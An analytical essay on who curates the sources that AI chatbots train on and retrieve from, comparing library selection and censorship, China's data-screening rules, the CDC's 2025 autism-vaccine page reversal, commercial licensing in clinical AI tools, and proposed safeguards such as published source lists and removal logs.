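The editors who keep false documents out of a collection can also keep out true ones, and users are unlikely to notice. A reader who knows the subject may object to a false statement in an answer, but nothing in the answer shows that a document was left out. Suppose a health ministry's chatbot answers only from approved guidance, and the editors leave out a report on deaths in the ministry's own hospitals. A patient who asks how safe the hospitals are would get a fluent answer with working links that support each sentence, and no sign that the report exists.

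Search engines omit things too, but they show a list of links, so users can see that sources disagree or that a familiar one is missing. Einarsson and colleagues point out that a chatbot replaces this list with a single composed answer. Reviewers in their Icelandic study objected to many of the web pages, but Einarsson and colleagues are wary of restricting which sources a public service may use. They also note that people dispute whether AI providers should judge sources at all.

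### Selection and censorship

Librarians have long argued about the power to decide which sources people can use. Pinnell-Stevens's *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace* calls *Not Censorship But Selection*, a 1953 essay by the library scholar Lester Asheim, the definitive statement on when choosing books becomes censorship. Asheim gives three reasons why a reader might not find James Joyce's *Ulysses* in a library. Customs officers may have kept it out of the country, a local pressure group may have forced it off the shelves, or the librarian may have decided not to buy it. The reader goes without the book in every case, so Asheim asks why librarians call the last one selection.

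He argues that in many towns the library is the only real source of books, so its refusal to stock a book works as a ban. He therefore rejects the defense that a librarian controls only one building. He also admits that librarians and censors use much the same standards, such as the author's sincerity and the likely effect on readers, and that people tend to find the books they agree with sincere and well written.

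Asheim distinguishes selection from censorship by how people apply the standards for choosing books. A selector looks for reasons to keep a book and judges its content as a whole, while a censor looks for reasons to reject it and may object to a single phrase or to the author's politics. Asheim also considers it censorship when a librarian rejects a book out of fear of trouble that nobody has made yet.

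This works well for judging the editors of an AI system's collection, who can also leave out a sound report because they fear a minister's reaction. Other parts of the essay apply less well. Asheim's library has to reject some books because it lacks the space and money for all of them. An index has room for almost any document, but its editors have limited time to read them. Lack of time is a fair reason to leave out documents nobody has read, but not a document that an editor read and disliked.

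Asheim would keep a flawed book that had enough merit, because an intelligent adult can weigh the flaws. But a chatbot's user never sees the whole book. One wrong dose in an excellent handbook could reach a patient without the surrounding text that might arouse suspicion, so the editors of a medical collection have good reason to look for grounds to reject a source. By Asheim's test, they would be acting like censors. Their approach seems right for doses, but it would remove most of the debate from a collection on whether Iceland should join the EU.

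A library can put opposing books on the same shelf and let the reader choose. In an AI system, the search and the model filter the collection again after the editors have chosen the sources. If the search returns only three passages per question, a minority view could be in the collection for years without appearing in an answer. Bixler (1956), in *Censorship and Selection*, called a library's book collection the basic evidence of how well the librarian chooses. An inspector judging an AI system would have to read its answers as well as its collection.

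### How China screens what models learn

China regulates generative AI services through its Interim Measures of 2023, and more detailed technical requirements explain how to comply. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* links the requirements on data sources to Article 7 of the Measures. A national standard aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation of the standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025).

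In China, a company must check a random sample of a source's content before collecting training data from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect anything from that source. It must check again after collecting the data, and then filter out individual items. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* traces the 5% rule to an October 2023 draft that required companies to blacklist such sources.

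A source can be a whole web domain, so the 5% limit can exclude many acceptable pages. If 600 of a news site's 10,000 articles break the rules, models lose the other 9,400 as well. Companies also have reason to avoid sites near the limit. If 4% of a site's pages break the rules and a company samples 100 pages, the sample has about a one in five chance of exceeding 5%. A cautious company may leave the site out altogether, much as Asheim's librarian avoids trouble in advance.

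The standard lists 31 risks, 29 of which are the main ones for screening sources. CSET wrote that an earlier draft focused on content the Communist Party finds objectionable, such as pornography, bullying and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024) covers a companion draft, whose definition of safety also included censoring unflattering portrayals of China.

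The standard also requires at least 90% of sampled output to be free of all 31 risks. Its accuracy rules tell companies to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", which leaves no obvious place for a true claim that most people reject. A service must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, but it must answer all others. A user who asks an awkward but permitted question therefore gets an answer from a model trained on screened text, with no refusal to make them suspicious.

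DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard. CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

The 5% rule controls what a model learns in training, which has different effects from controlling what a system can look up.

| | Control of training data | Control of retrieval |
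|---|---|---|
| What users lose | Facts the model would have learned | Documents the system could have cited |
| How outsiders can detect it | By questioning the model | By reading the list of sources, if the owner publishes one |
| How to reverse it | Train the model further | Add the document |
| What gets around it | Giving the model the missing document | Answers from the model's memory |

A government that wanted to keep a subject out of the answers would need both kinds of control, because each leaves a gap that the other can close.

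### Chatbots built on official texts

In May 2024, an institute under China's internet regulator announced a closed AI system. Zhuang reported in the South China Morning Post that it drew largely on Xi Jinping Thought, the president's political philosophy. The regulator called the system "secure and reliable", and a hospital might describe its own closed system the same way.

Table.Media (2024) objected that the chatbot was mainly an aid for administrators, for example in navigating databases, and that Xi's philosophy played a secondary role. According to The Independent's *China's latest AI chatbot is trained on President Xi Jinping's political ideology*, six of the chatbot's seven databases were mostly about information technology, though the regulator supplied those too. News reports said the institute had trained the model on these texts. An aid for navigating databases would normally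 retrieve texts from them as well, so the institute may control both what the model is trained on and what it retrieves.

South-Central Minzu University has a model that covers official policy on China's ethnic groups. Its builders collected about 13 million characters of Party theory, textbooks and history, 44 million of regulations and academic papers, and 40 million from websites. They continued training an open model, Qwen2-7B, on this collection and added retrieval. The university believes that the content's "positive energy" fundamentally settles the question of the model's values.

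In *从“通用”到“垂直”* ("From general to vertical"), Zhang and Duan (2026) argue that models for ideological education are more accurate, reliable and safe than general ones because they learn from high-quality, relevant material. Publishers make nearly the same argument for vetted medical sources. The argument can therefore justify a bad collection as easily as a good one, unless people outside the institution can challenge its editors' choices.

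Governments also curate sources for ordinary reasons, such as supporting research. In July 2026, China unveiled Aocang, a national collection of scientific data for AI research that the Chinese Academy of Sciences' library built with nearly 100 institutions (China Daily, *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research*, 2026). The US government runs PubMed for similar reasons.

### When the CDC reversed its page on vaccines

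Official sources in democracies can change under political direction too. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to state plainly that vaccines do not cause autism. Its *Autism and Vaccines* (2024) added that no vaccine ingredient had a known link to autism.

On 19 November 2025, the CDC replaced its page on autism and vaccines. The new version called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim" and said that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime opponent of vaccines, told the New York Times that he had personally ordered the change, according to an article carried by POZ. FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025) reports that, according to former CDC leaders and current officials, career staff had no part in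 it.

The CDC argued on its new page that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" of a link between vaccines and autism. The department's spokesman called the revision a "common-sense update" in line with "gold standard science". No study can rule out a possibility completely, so by that standard nobody could make an evidence-based claim that anything is safe. CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* reports that researchers in seven countries have run about 40 high-quality studies of 5.6 million people since 1998 without finding a link.

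The page also misused a Danish study of 1.2 million children, which found no association between the aluminium in vaccines and autism. As FactCheck.org explains, the page picked out results from two of the study's 15 supplementary figures and tables. The study's secondary analyses included more than 540 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 27 of those would look significant by chance even if vaccines had no effect.

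The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk. A footnote attributed this to an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, whose vote had helped Kennedy win confirmation. According to *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026), the agency had revised the page again by July 2026 but still said there that the claim in the heading was not evidence-based.

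Suppose a parent had asked a chatbot about autism the day after the November change. A system that searched an allow-list that included the CDC's domain could have found the new page immediately. A system that used a stored copy would have given the old answer until its next update, and would have been right only because the copy was out of date. A system that split the new page into chunks might have retrieved the heading without the text that contradicted it, or the text without the heading. All three could have included a working link to an official page that supported their answer.

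One edit to a document can correct every later answer that depends on it, and Kennedy's order likewise affected any system that relied on the CDC's page.

A model's training may not protect against this, even though the training data includes many statements that vaccines do not cause autism, because models defer to authority. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on trivia questions, adding a note that attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of the models, the note overturned 45–88% of the answers that had been right without it. More authoritative labels had a larger effect.

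*Confident but Conflicted* (2026) found a small effect of this kind in all four models it tested. The models moved further towards clearly false claims when the source was more prestigious, and furthest when it was the World Health Organization. But when claims were worded in absolute terms, the models moved away from them, and moved further away when the source was prestigious. Neither study tested the CDC page, and developers may have taken special care with vaccines when training their models.

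The right answer from a system bound to official sources depended on the question. If a parent asked what the CDC says, the system should have described the CDC's revised page accurately and given the date of the change. A parent who asked whether vaccines cause autism should have been told that large studies have found no link, that the CDC now disputes this, and that the American Academy of Pediatrics rejects the CDC's revision. A system limited to CDC pages could not have given the second answer. It would have needed approved sources from other bodies and an instruction to report disagreements between them.

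The owner could also have held the new page back. Software can compare each new version of a page with the stored one and send any reversal on a high-stakes subject to an editor. The next reversal may be a genuine warning about a drug, so the editor needs grounds for telling it apart from a misleading change. Under Asheim's distinction, an editor who rejects the page because it misrepresents the Danish study, rather than because Kennedy ordered it, is judging the content and not the author, and would accept a well-founded warning from an official they disliked. The editors of a health department's own chatbot would find it hard to reject the page on either ground, since they work for the person who ordered the change.

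### Licences and advertising

Companies choose sources partly based on what they can get permission to use. OpenEvidence, the clinical tool, started with freely available US government material, including the CDC's, and later signed licences with publishers, according to Martyniuk and McNeil's *OpenEvidence* (2026). By April 2026 it had agreements with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network, Wiley, Cochrane and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which writes cancer treatment guidelines. The company has also trained its model on the full text of the *New England Journal*, so that licence affects both the model's training and the sources it can retrieve.

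A journal that has not licensed its full text may still appear through its abstracts, but an abstract gives the search much less to match. Suppose software splits a full article into 30 chunks and an abstract into one. The article has 30 chances to match a doctor's question, and it may include a dose that the abstract omits. Doctors could then see licensed journals more often even if nobody at the company intended it. Small journals and those in poorer countries probably have the least to offer in a licensing negotiation.

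Martyniuk and McNeil, who work in Canadian university libraries, asked OpenEvidence about cervical screening twice, a month apart, and compared its reports with UpToDate's article.

| | OpenEvidence, April 2026 | OpenEvidence, May 2026 | UpToDate |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 13 | 23 | 74 |
| From American sources | 92% | 83% | 68% |
| From the past two years | 54% | 52% | 22% |
| Lists authors and their disclosures | No | No | Yes |

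The comparison used only one question, so it can't establish the cause of the American slant. Licences might contribute, but the tool also treats its users as practising in the United States by default.

Advertising keeps OpenEvidence free for doctors, while UpToDate costs $579 a year. But OpenEvidence's advertisers have an interest in which treatments its answers mention, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether advertising or licences affect what it cites.

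Researchers could test the effect of a licence by asking the same questions before and after it began:

effect = (L₂ − L₁) − (U₂ − U₁),

where L₁ and L₂ are the shares of relevant articles from the newly licensed journal that the tool cited before and after, and U₁ and U₂ are the same shares for similar journals without a licence. If the licensed journal went from 10% to 18% and the others from 10% to 12%, the licence would account for about 6 points. This would not prove favouritism, because full text makes an article more useful. Researchers would also have to ask each question several times, since the tool's references change from month to month, and they would need answers that somebody saved before the licence started. A test of advertising could compare how often the tool recommends an advertiser's drug and an equally good rival, but it would need the company's records of who advertised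 and when.

UpToDate's Expert AI leaves other publishers nothing to negotiate. Their research reaches the user only if one of UpToDate's authors decides to discuss it.

### Whether users are better off without gatekeepers

Defenders of vetted collections reply that open search has gatekeepers too. A search company's ranking can hide a page as effectively as an editor's rejection, and the web answers in the Icelandic study never cited the public broadcaster, although nobody had decided to exclude it. The defenders are right that an open system doesn't show users everything. But the broadcaster's omission disappeared after a small change in the set-up, while a deliberate exclusion is likely to last as long as the person who wants it stays in charge.

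They also point out that professions have always relied on selected references. Doctors trusted UpToDate and lawyers trusted published law reports long before chatbots. But a professional can often tell when something is missing, and a new parent lacks the experience to do that. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that John Snyder, a paediatrician in Massachusetts, had turned to the CDC for 30 years and stopped when it changed.

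The last reply is that users can go elsewhere, as they could in the United States. Some paediatricians there now write their own guidance for families. *Under RFK Jr, CDC Turns Against Scientific Consensus On Autism And Vaccines* (Simmons, 2025) also mentions the Vaccine Integrity Project, an independent source formed in April 2025.

Switching to another service helps much less when it has the same limits. In China, the search engine Baidu and several social media platforms have built DeepSeek's model into their services, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). Someone who leaves a chatbot for a search engine may therefore get an answer from the same model. Global Voices calls this kind of censorship "proactive and invisible" because the model never produces the unwanted content.

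### Safeguards

A published list of sources lets specialists and excluded publishers see what is missing, which users can't do from the answers alone. A list of millions of articles has to be searchable. The owner should also publish the selection criteria, but criteria alone prove little. China's 5% rule is public, and Asheim knew that selectors and censors can cite the same standards. Outsiders learn more from a record of the documents editors rejected, with the reason for each.

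A public log of removals would show what the owner took out, when and why. It should also cover edits, such as the CDC's, which reversed the meaning of its page but kept the heading. Critics could show what had changed partly because other people had saved the earlier version. If the owner keeps every old version, critics don't have to rely on other people's copies. Some entries will have to be brief, for example if a document exposed a patient's name, but the log can still record the removal.

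An appeal is worth little if the editor who rejected the document also decides the appeal. Propagandists and advertisers would probably file many of the complaints, so the rules should limit appeals to arguments about the document itself. Asheim similarly accepted that readers may try to persuade a library that a book is bad, but not that they may threaten the library over something unrelated. Appeals also depend on the published list, because people must notice an omission before they can complain about it.

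Independent curators would be less exposed to orders like Kennedy's, but governments can get around formal independence. Within months of taking office, Kennedy dismissed every member of the CDC's vaccine advisory board and appointed replacements, some of them prominent vaccine sceptics. Curators also need money to keep their collections current. Evrópuvefur is editorially independent, but its archive went out of date after its state funding ended in 2013. Curators therefore need fixed terms and several years' funding, as well as a promise that nobody will tell them what to approve.

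When different owners run competing collections, each owner has less power. If two owners each independently leave out an important document 10% of the time, both will leave it out 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). The benefit shrinks if the same law or funder influences both. Letting users set their own source filters spreads the power further, but users can only add sources they know about.

A system could answer each question from two collections separately and tell the user when the answers differ. After November 2025, answers from a CDC collection and an American Academy of Pediatrics collection would have differed on vaccines and autism, and a parent would have known to look further. The parent might also have concluded that scientists were evenly divided, so the system would have to explain the evidence for each answer.

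Small countries may struggle to maintain even one collection. Their cheapest safeguard is probably an audit in which outside experts list the documents they expect the system to use for a sample of questions, then check whether those documents ever appear in its answers.
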